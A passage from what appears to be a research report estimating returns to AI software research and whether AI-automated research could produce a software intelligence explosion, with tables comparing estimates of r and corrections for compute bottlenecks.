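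|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

A field's cumulative input equals about three years of input at the current rate if yearly input has long grown by about 40% a year, and about ten years if it has grown by about 10% a year. After three years of faster growth, cumulative input in the second field is still growing only about two-thirds as fast as yearly input. Most of the staff data cover roughly three years, so using 0.86 as the growth of cumulative input could overstate it considerably. Starting the count at zero when the data begin makes the error larger, because cumulative input then appears to be growing by 0.93 log points a year after three years. Duplicated work further slows the adjustment of cumulative growth to the faster growth in yearly input, because the law of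 motion adds up R to the power λ, which grows more slowly than R.

The right starting stock also depends on how much old research still matters. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithms that suited GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. If much of the earlier work no longer helps, the effective stock is smaller, and its growth rate catches up with that of yearly input sooner. A common way to set the stock is to divide the first year's input by the growth rate of input in the years before it. AI companies' records are poorest for those years, so a careful estimate of r should be repeated with several starting stocks.

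## Estimating r from past data

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill give the figures for this calculation for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. They count staff and compute as research input and weight each by its share of research spending, as in the formula from Cunningham and colleagues.

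### One case in full

OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year (2.3-fold) and its compute by about 1.3 (3.7-fold). Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending between 0.59 and 0.75, and use 0.67. Research input therefore grew each year by

$$g_R = 0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 \approx 1.15$$

Software efficiency grew by about 1.1 log points a year, or threefold, so

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R} = \frac{1.1}{1.15} \approx 0.96$$

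Each doubling of research input came with slightly less than one doubling of efficiency.

Compute's share of spending hardly affects the estimate of r, which only varies from 0.93 to 0.99 across the range that Ho and Whitfill consider. The choice of inputs matters more, since staff alone would give 1.29 and compute alone 0.85. The compute figure is based on OpenAI's annual spending, so it may understate growth in the amount of compute the company bought. If the price of compute fell by 26% a year, the quantity grew by 1.6 log points and r drops to 0.81.

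Dividing growth rates works if input and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works if input merely keeps rising, as long as λ is high. Recent research then makes up most of the running total of R to the power λ, so it hardly matters how input grew in earlier years. When λ is low, older research makes up more of the total and the ratio can be badly wrong.

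### Davidson's value of 1.25

Davidson also started from this ratio when he set r for software in his 2023 model. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a best guess of 1.25, with a low value of 0.8 and a high value of 5.

For output, Davidson used Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved every 16 months, which means output grew at a continuous rate of 52% a year. For input, he used Tamay Besiroglu's estimates of the number of people publishing in three branches of machine learning, weighted by the average pay of scientists in each author's country. Adjusted for inflation, input between 2012 and 2020 grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs. Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives an r of 2.6, which Davidson rounded to 2.5.

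Davidson then halved the result. Cotra had made a similar adjustment in Bio Anchors, because researchers working on image recognition can quickly see whether an idea helps, whereas nobody has yet trained the kind of AI she was forecasting. Davidson added that the areas where people measure progress may be those where it is fastest. But he also noted that some new methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which is a reason to expect the opposite.

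The halving is a judgment, and it has a large effect. Without it, r would be 2.5, and Davidson's model would predict AI that can do all cognitive tasks about three years earlier. The choice of input data matters just as much. If Davidson had used the growth in language-processing authors, r would have been 1.44 before the halving and 0.72 after it. He used computer vision instead, which made sense because the efficiency data also come from image recognition. But he thought that even these input figures were probably too high, in which case r is higher than he calculated.

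He used the same method for computer hardware, comparing real spending on semiconductor research with the amount of computation a dollar buys.

| Period | Growth of cumulative research per year | Growth of computation per dollar per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

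Davidson chose an r of 5.2 for hardware, about four times his value for software. Part of this gap comes from how he made the two estimates. He halved only the software figure, and without the halving, the hardware value is about twice the software value. The hardware calculation also uses cumulative research, while the software one uses the yearly number of authors. If the number of authors grew more slowly before 2012, cumulative research grew by less than 20% a year and r for software should be higher. He also attributed all of the growth in computation per dollar to research, although manufacturing experience probably lowered costs too.

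The value of r can also change within a field. For hardware, it was 7.1 in the decades before 2008 and 4.3 in the decade after, so an estimate from one period of software research may not hold in the next.

### Fitting the law of motion

The other methods that Erdil and colleagues survey estimate λ and β from the law of motion, without assuming balanced growth. In logarithms, the law is

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}\right) = \log\theta - \beta\log A + \lambda\log R$$

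This equation has three unknowns, θ, β and λ, so a modeller needs the growth rate of A over at least three periods, which takes four measurements of A. Random variation in the data means more measurements are needed. These methods don't need a figure for the starting stock of past research, because the initial level of A already reflects it.

Linear regression treats the equation as a straight-line relationship. For each period, the modeller records how fast efficiency grew, how high it was at the start and how much research took place, then finds the β and λ that best fit all the periods. This requires frequent measurements and efficiency that rises in every period, because the regression uses the logarithm of the growth rate, which is undefined for rates of zero or less. Data on the whole American economy don't meet this condition because productivity fell between 1976 and 1983.

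Maximum likelihood estimation can handle such declines. The modeller adds a description of the random variation to the law of motion and finds the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. With plenty of data and a good description of the randomness, this is the most accurate of the methods, but the description is hard to get right. Erdil and colleagues found that the estimate of r changes substantially depending on whether units of research done at the same time are affected by the same random variation.

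Bayesian estimation is the only one of these three methods that works with very little data. The modeller starts with a probability distribution over the parameters, called a prior, and updates it using the available measurements. Even a single measurement yields an estimate, but the prior then strongly influences the result.

### Why λ and β are hard to separate

If research input and efficiency have both grown smoothly, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so no method can estimate the two separately. In the equation above, rising research input raises the growth rate through λ, while rising efficiency lowers it through β. Under balanced growth, these effects cancel exactly for any λ and β with the right ratio.

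Real series are never perfectly smooth, but they can be close enough to cause the same problem. If the logarithms of A and R have a correlation of ρ, then n observations are only as useful for separating the two parameters as

$$n(1-\rho^2)$$

observations of uncorrelated series. Erdil and colleagues apply this to the data that Bloom and colleagues compiled on American productivity and research. The correlation is 0.974, so 66 yearly observations are worth about three.

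Their maximum likelihood fit to these data gives a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51). They estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, much more precisely, at 0.25 (standard error 0.056). This is close to the 0.27 that comes from dividing the growth rates and a little below the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported.

This precision depends on assuming that λ is positive. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. A test of whether λ differs from zero gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to rule out that research input has no effect. The estimate of 0.25 is therefore informative only to someone who has other reasons to believe that this measure of research drives productivity.

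### Computer chess

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers regularly publish how much its playing strength has improved, and Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into equivalent reductions in computing time. They treated a gain of 99 rating points as equal to a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on the project's main testing platform. Because the number of tests doesn't closely track efficiency, λ and β are easier to estimate separately than in the American productivity data.

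The 255 measurements of efficiency include a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. To allow for such jumps, the maximum likelihood estimation assumed random variation in which large shocks are fairly common. It gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r.

Unlike the productivity data, these data provide evidence that research input matters. The test of whether λ differs from zero gave a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and found that it assigned the remaining data about 16 times the probability assigned by a version in which research had no effect. They still regard the evidence as weaker than they would like. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

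Dividing growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, since Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. But if r is 0.83, input growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish was improving much faster than its research input could support in the long run, and dividing growth rates assumes that this temporary pace would continue.

Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than those for other software because the data are better, and describes it as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion. The estimate also measures the computing time needed to run the program, which corresponds to the running efficiency in the simple feedback model. The input measure is less suitable because tests use computing power, so an r based on them is a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers grew but computing power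 for tests did not. The λ of 0.39 is one of the few direct estimates of λ for software and is well below Davidson's 0.7, but it has the same limitation because it describes the effect of running more tests at once, not of employing more people.

### Fields with a single growth rate

Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation for four fields where the only output figure is an average rate of progress. They measured input by the number of different authors with relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications.

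The study's prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. Adding a single growth rate for each field narrowed this interval considerably. In computer vision, where efficiency doubled every nine months, the median was 1.44 and the 90% interval ran from 0.82 to 2.42. Much of the narrowing comes from another part of the prior, which treats steady exponential growth in both research effort and software efficiency as the typical case. The estimate therefore tends to stay close to the simple ratio of the two growth rates, which was 1.45 in computer vision. In chess, the only software field in the study with enough data to test this ratio, it was almost three times too high.

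The other three fields each have problems of their own:

- **Reinforcement learning** has a median r of 1.58. The measure is how much practice a system needs to learn a task, which isn't the same as the compute needed to train or run it.
- **SAT solvers**, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, have a median of 3.54. Their efficiency doubled about every two years, but this figure is an inference. A study had found that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined that finding with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware.
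- **Linear programming**, a method for finding the best way to allocate limited resources, has a median of 1.08. Solvers became nine times as efficient over 20 years. The simple ratio was 1.51, so the Bayesian method made a larger difference here than in the other fields.

The separate estimates of λ for these fields are not credible. All four medians are above 1, from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The intervals also include lower values. Ho and Whitfill call such estimates unrealistic but hope the ratio is still usable when the individual exponents are not.

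In computer vision, the choice of data can greatly change the estimate of r. Davidson divided efficiency growth of 52% a year by input growth of 20%, which gives 2.6. The nine-month doubling time that Erdil and colleagues used amounts to efficiency growth of 92% a year, and their simple ratio of 1.45 implies that input grew by about 64%. Dividing Davidson's output figure by their input figure would give an r of 0.8, and the reverse pairing would give 4.6. Input growth probably differs partly because Erdil and colleagues counted only papers about both computer vision and deep learning (the use of large neural networks), which was still a small field in 2012.

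### Language models

Ho and Whitfill extended the Bayesian approach to language models, using the number of papers instead of the number of authors. They counted papers that OpenAlex classifies under both natural language processing and deep learning. They estimated r at 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, the same method gives 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09.

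The language model interval lies entirely above 1, which would support an explosion if taken at face value, but the estimate is about twice the 0.96 calculated from OpenAI's staff and compute. Both calculations use estimates of how quickly language models have become more efficient to train, so most of the difference probably comes from how they measure research input. The number of papers on language models has grown roughly half as fast as OpenAI's combined input of staff and compute.

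Neither measure is clearly right, because both leave out ideas from outside OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill suspect that counting academic staff and compute alongside OpenAI's would raise r, though they accept that ideas from outside the leading companies may matter less at the frontier.

To estimate software progress, Ho and Whitfill had to assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate and that all software from a given year is equally good. Their model also has no separate term for training data.

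Ho and Whitfill's broadest objection is about how far Jones's equation can be extrapolated. Jones designed it for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, research input would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has tested the equation under such conditions. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now be more informative.

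### The estimates compared

The table below lists these estimates. The intervals for chess and the American economy are approximate 90% ranges calculated from the standard errors. Davidson's range for software is his own judgment, and his range for hardware covers the different periods he examined.

| Field and period | Output measure | Input measure | r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
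| American economy, 1948–2014 | Productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer hardware, 2006–2022 | Computation per dollar | Real research spending | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | *Takeoff speeds report* |
| AI software, from image recognition, 2012–2020 | Compute to match AlexNet | Authors weighted by pay | 1.25 (2.5 before halving) | 0.8 to 5 | *Takeoff speeds report* |
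| Computer chess, from 2013 | Computing time for a given strength | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training compute | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision, from 2012 | Training compute | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Practice needed | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
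| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Solver efficiency | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Solver efficiency | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models, from 2012 | Training compute | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Training compute | Staff and compute | 0.96 | – | Calculated from Ho and Whitfill |

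The intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. They assume that the law of motion is correct and that the series measure the right things. The known errors push r in both directions:

| Error | Effect on the estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Counts of authors or papers leave out compute that has grown faster | Too high |
| Compute spending ignores falling prices | Too high |
| People measure progress mainly where it is fast | Too high |
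| Measured efficiency includes gains that came from larger training runs | Too high |
| Output includes better data, but input leaves out fast-growing spending on data | Too high |
| Efficiency is growing faster than research input can sustain, as in chess | Too high |
| Input covers only a new subfield or one fast-growing company | Too low |
| Headcount includes a growing share of people who do no research | Too low |
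| Average researcher quality is falling | Too low |
| Yearly input stands in for cumulative input soon after hiring speeds up | Too low |
| Output leaves out fast-growing gains from post-training | Too low |
| Training efficiency stands in for running efficiency | Either |
| Researchers move into fields because progress there looks promising | Either |

Several of these errors are large enough to move an estimate of r across 1. Gains that depend on scale could account for a quarter to a half of r. Raising the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to tenfold, to include post-training, would roughly double r. Nobody knows the size of most of the other errors, so we have no good reason to assume they cancel out.

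Selection is a particular concern because the table can include only fields where someone has measured both progress and research. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues on why the falling price of light had to be left out. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and Bloom and colleagues couldn't construct a data series covering all the relevant research. AI software has a similar problem because its progress draws on several fields as well as on better chips and data.

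### Whether r is above 1

Most of the central estimates of r for software are above 1. The estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers, linear programming and language models all use the same Bayesian method and publication database. If author and paper counts understate how fast research input has grown, all of these estimates are too high. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be.

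Only the estimates for SAT solvers and language models have intervals entirely above 1. The SAT estimate depends on an indirect figure for progress in a field quite unlike AI research. The language model estimate is the most relevant in the table, but it falls below 1 when research input is measured by OpenAI's staff and compute. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is also below 1. If the chess model is right and its errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that r for Stockfish exceeds 1 is only about 12%.

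Researchers disagree about how strongly similar evidence supports the possibility of a software-driven explosion. In their 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson conclude that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Epoch AI finds it very plausible that r for software exceeds 1, but does not think the data are strong evidence that software alone could produce an explosion. Estimates that adjust for more factors fall close to the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates 1.07 for efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

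The table supports the claim that returns to software research are higher than returns to research across the economy, since every central estimate for software is at least three times the figure of 0.25 for the US economy. The value of r for AI software is much less certain, and anything from about 0.7 to 3 is a reasonable reading of the evidence. If input means the number of researchers, r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1. If input also includes compute, r is about equally likely to be above or below 1.

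## Correcting r for experimental compute

Historical estimates of r come from years in which AI companies added both researchers and chips. A software intelligence explosion would happen with a fixed supply of chips, so the historical r may be too high for it. The size of any overestimate depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Some evidence suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that, of the areas of software Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This match does not show whether researchers could have made the same progress with less compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini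 models who guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme about five times faster. This would imply an elasticity of progress to compute of about 0.7, though the guess may also include the benefits of larger training runs.

### When labour and compute have constant shares

The simplest correction uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input has a constant elasticity. With L for research labour and E for experimental compute,

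$$R = L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}$$

A 1% increase in labour raises research input by α%, no matter how scarce compute is. If companies divide their budgets well between labour and compute, α equals labour's share of that spending.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, labour and compute all triple every year. Research input then triples too, and r is 1. Now suppose AI takes over all the research and compute stops growing. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, but research input rises only by a factor of 2 to the power α. If α is one half, that is 1.41. Putting L = cA and a constant E into the law of motion gives

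$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates only if αλ is greater than β, or equivalently if αr is greater than 1. In this example αr is 0.5. If the first doubling takes six months and λ is 1, the next two take 8.5 and 12 months. Without the correction, a modeller would predict a doubling every six months indefinitely.

The lower labour's share, the higher r has to be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a labour share of about 70%, based on American data for research in general, so an r of 1.43 would be enough. AI research spends far more of its budget on compute. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which means r has to exceed 3. Their correction cuts the estimate for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32 and the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Even the top of the language-model interval falls from 3.21 to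 1.07.

Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 already includes this correction, so halving it again would be a mistake.

Faster software progress could offset the correction. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while labour and compute tripled, r would be 2.1 before the correction and 1.05 after it, assuming α is one half.

### When the historical r counts only labour

Many estimates of r divide software progress by the growth of researchers alone. This introduces a different error, because the calculation credits researchers with progress that came from extra compute. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the labour-only ratio is

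$$\frac{g_A}{g_L} = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)\,r\,\frac{g_E}{g_L}$$

The first term on the right is the value that applies when compute is fixed. The second is the contribution of past growth in compute, which must be removed. Multiplying the labour-only ratio by α removes exactly this contribution only if labour and compute grew at the same rate.

The table assumes that efficiency triples every year and that α is one half.

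| Yearly growth of labour | Yearly growth of compute | r from both inputs | r from labour alone | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 1.06 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 3-fold | None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, halving the labour-only ratio gives 0.79, which is still 50% too high. In the last row, the labour-only ratio needs no correction because the historical progress took place with fixed compute. AI research is much closer to the second row than to the last.

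*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives one of the most recent estimates of r, finds an explosion in 49% of its simulations, but it measures research input by staff growth and explicitly leaves out experimental compute. If experimental compute grew as fast as Ho and Whitfill estimate it did at OpenAI, and α is one half, including it lowers the paper's central estimate of r for efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.43.

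### The ceiling on the speed of progress

A Cobb-Douglas function lets an unlimited supply of AI researchers produce unlimited research input, even with a single chip for experiments. The CES function, which Davidson's 2023 model uses to combine inputs, can represent a stricter limit. With equal weights, and with both inputs set to 1 at today's level,

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

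As ρ approaches 0, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function with α at one half. When ρ is negative, L to the power ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If E stays at 1, only the compute term remains in the end:

$$\lim_{L\to\infty} R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}$$

At ρ = −0.4, the limit is 2^2.5, so no number of AI researchers could raise research input above about 5.7 times its present level.

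The value of −0.4 comes from manufacturing. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how readily firms can swap one input for another. Epoch AI cites Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argues that a value this low would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson's response, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), translates values of ρ into maximum speeds. He reports economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply a maximum of between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

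The table shows the speed of progress for different amounts of research labour, with compute fixed and both speed and labour measured relative to today.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | 102 |
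| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

These figures follow Davidson in treating R as the speed of progress itself, which means setting λ to 1. With λ at 0.7, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls from 5.7 to 3.4. With λ at 1 and the same ρ, the ceiling is 2.8 if compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of one half, and 20 if it has a weight of 0.3.

Acceleration can end long before progress reaches the ceiling. In the CES function, the elasticity of research input to labour is no longer constant. With E at 1 it is

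$$\alpha(L) = \frac{L^{\rho}}{L^{\rho}+1}$$

This elasticity starts at one half and falls as labour grows. Progress speeds up only while the elasticity multiplied by r exceeds 1. If r is 2.4, Davidson and Houlden's median before they correct for compute, acceleration stops once research labour reaches 2.3 times its present level at ρ = −0.4, 5.4 times at ρ = −0.2, and 29 times at ρ = −0.1. Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI had arrived at its claim about a tenfold improvement, but this calculation supports something close to it. If automation increased research labour thirtyfold at once, progress would jump to a higher speed and then start slowing down at all three values of ρ.

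Such a jump could still matter a lot. Suppose r and λ are both 1, software efficiency now improves threefold a year, and AI labour immediately raises research input to its ceiling of 5.7 times the current level. Efficiency would improve about sevenfold in the first year. In the second year it would improve 1.9-fold, because ideas keep getting harder to find and research input can't rise any further.

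### Data from four AI companies

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies directly. They first worked out what each value would imply for an explosion. If σ is below 1, compute limits research input, and an explosion requires a negative β, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas condition applies and αr has to exceed 1. If σ is above 1, AI labour can almost entirely replace compute, so the uncorrected r only has to exceed 1.

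Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher, and the size of this shift reveals σ. With w for the wage and p for the price of compute, the relationship is

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma\ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

Whitfill and Wu fitted it to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They took wages from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They also allowed for lasting differences between the companies.

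This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, yet it took up a growing share of research budgets. If companies had needed the two in fairly fixed proportions, they would have spent a growing share on researchers.

A second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, because a larger frontier model makes each relevant experiment more expensive. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. The cost of a frontier-sized experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies had spent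 a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if researchers could not replace them.

The table shows how the estimates of σ change with the sample and the data. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Sample or data | Input is compute | Input is frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
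| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the bottom row is an exception. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the σ estimate for compute from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes labour and compute from substitutes to complements. However, 0.89 is only about one standard error below the threshold of 1, and with equal weights it would still allow progress to become about 300 times faster.

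A more basic problem with the estimate of σ for frontier experiments is that Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a fixed third of training compute, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the fitted equation, so the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with prices, which is weak evidence about how companies use experiments.

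Whitfill and Wu rightly draw no firm conclusion about which version is correct. The version that uses compute has better data, but if it were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. Most of the variation comes from companies making their training runs larger over time, and prices and compute use may each affect the other. The model also treats all researchers as equally good. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

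### Whether researchers could get more from each experiment

Davidson thinks economic estimates of ρ exaggerate the bottleneck. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median. At ρ = −0.4, that improvement alone would reach the maximum possible speed-up. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but few people who work in AI would expect such a low limit.

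Abundant AI labour could get more out of a fixed supply of compute by designing experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early, testing ideas in smaller runs and optimising every part of the software. Davidson considers a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He expects substitution to be easier in AI research than in manufacturing, because a washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. His view of the maximum speed rests on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably dispute it.

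His argument about how much compute experiments need is more fundamental. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability with the same compute. Labour and experiments would then both grow with A, so research input would also grow with A, without a ceiling, whatever the value of ρ.

This doesn't restore the uncorrected r, however, because better algorithms also reduced the compute needed per experiment in the past. In the example where everything triples each year, the number of experiments would have grown ninefold, threefold from extra chips and threefold from efficiency. With equal shares, research input then grew 5.2-fold a year, and the historical r was 0.67 instead of 1. The full 0.67 could apply during an explosion, but it is still below 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, this calculation predicts exactly the same path as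 the earlier corrected value of 0.5, because the historical β already included the benefit of using less compute per experiment. That benefit therefore matters mainly if ρ is negative.

Sceptics can reply that only experiments close to the frontier are informative. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because they raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the frontier model in the same proportion. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a very strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a mild one, since the number of researchers rose over the same period and may have made up for the loss. Some methods also show their full benefit only in large runs,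 which limits how much researchers can learn from small ones.

Davidson also argues that AI researchers need only one good route to better software. If large experiments take too much compute, the researchers could improve the tools around a finished model or generate better training data. In economics, long-run estimates of substitution between inputs tend to be higher than short-run ones, possibly because firms invent methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the gains from such a route could run out. If training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double.

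Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and thinks the original Forethought report was probably a little too optimistic in assuming 0. He concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages. This is reasonable for the speed of progress, since a hundredfold increase in labour still makes progress six times faster at ρ = −0.2. It is less convincing for acceleration, which could end almost immediately at that value unless experiments also come to need less compute. He very tentatively puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. Epoch AI considers a software-only explosion unlikely by default, partly because software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic acceleration. It also calls the evidence low-quality and does not rule out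 a σ of 1 or more.

Experiments inside companies could narrow the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well, perhaps with AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help establish α but be little help in estimating ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research input 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.38-fold if it is −0.4, a difference no manager could detect. For a hundredfold increase in labour, the figures are 10 and 3.9, so it would be more useful to ask about much larger changes, or test them in experiments.

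## Correcting r for AI that becomes more able as well as cheaper

In the simplest takeoff model, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each as good as before. But developers usually use better methods to train a more able model rather than to run more copies of an old one. Forecasters therefore need a way to compare having better researchers with having more of them.

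### More researchers or better ones

Counting only the number of copies leaves out part of the feedback. Ord says a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also make their successors more intelligent, and the fastest path presumably combines greater efficiency with greater intelligence. Whitfill and Wu, who assume an AI that perfectly replaces human researchers, say in a footnote that explosive growth in efficiency would also bring explosive growth in intelligence if intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute grows.

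The simple model can also overstate the feedback, because it treats research input as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI notes that the standard equation implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The equation implies the same about copies of a mediocre AI.

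This problem is serious because AI could greatly increase the amount of research labor. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does expert-level research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ.

The simple model's estimate can be too low or too high, depending on what the AI can already do. If the AI matches human experts at every part of research, any further gain in ability adds to the progress the model predicts, so Ord is right to call the model a lower bound. If the AI still can't do some essential part of the work, extra copies don't help with that part, and the model's estimate is too high.

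### From 1.4 to 1.2

In Davidson and Houlden's model, software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when any other improvement, such as greater ability, speeds up AI progress as much as twice as many copies would. They start from the estimate of r for computer vision, about 1.4, and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Effect on r | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
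| Starting value, from computer vision | – | 1.4 | Statistical estimate |
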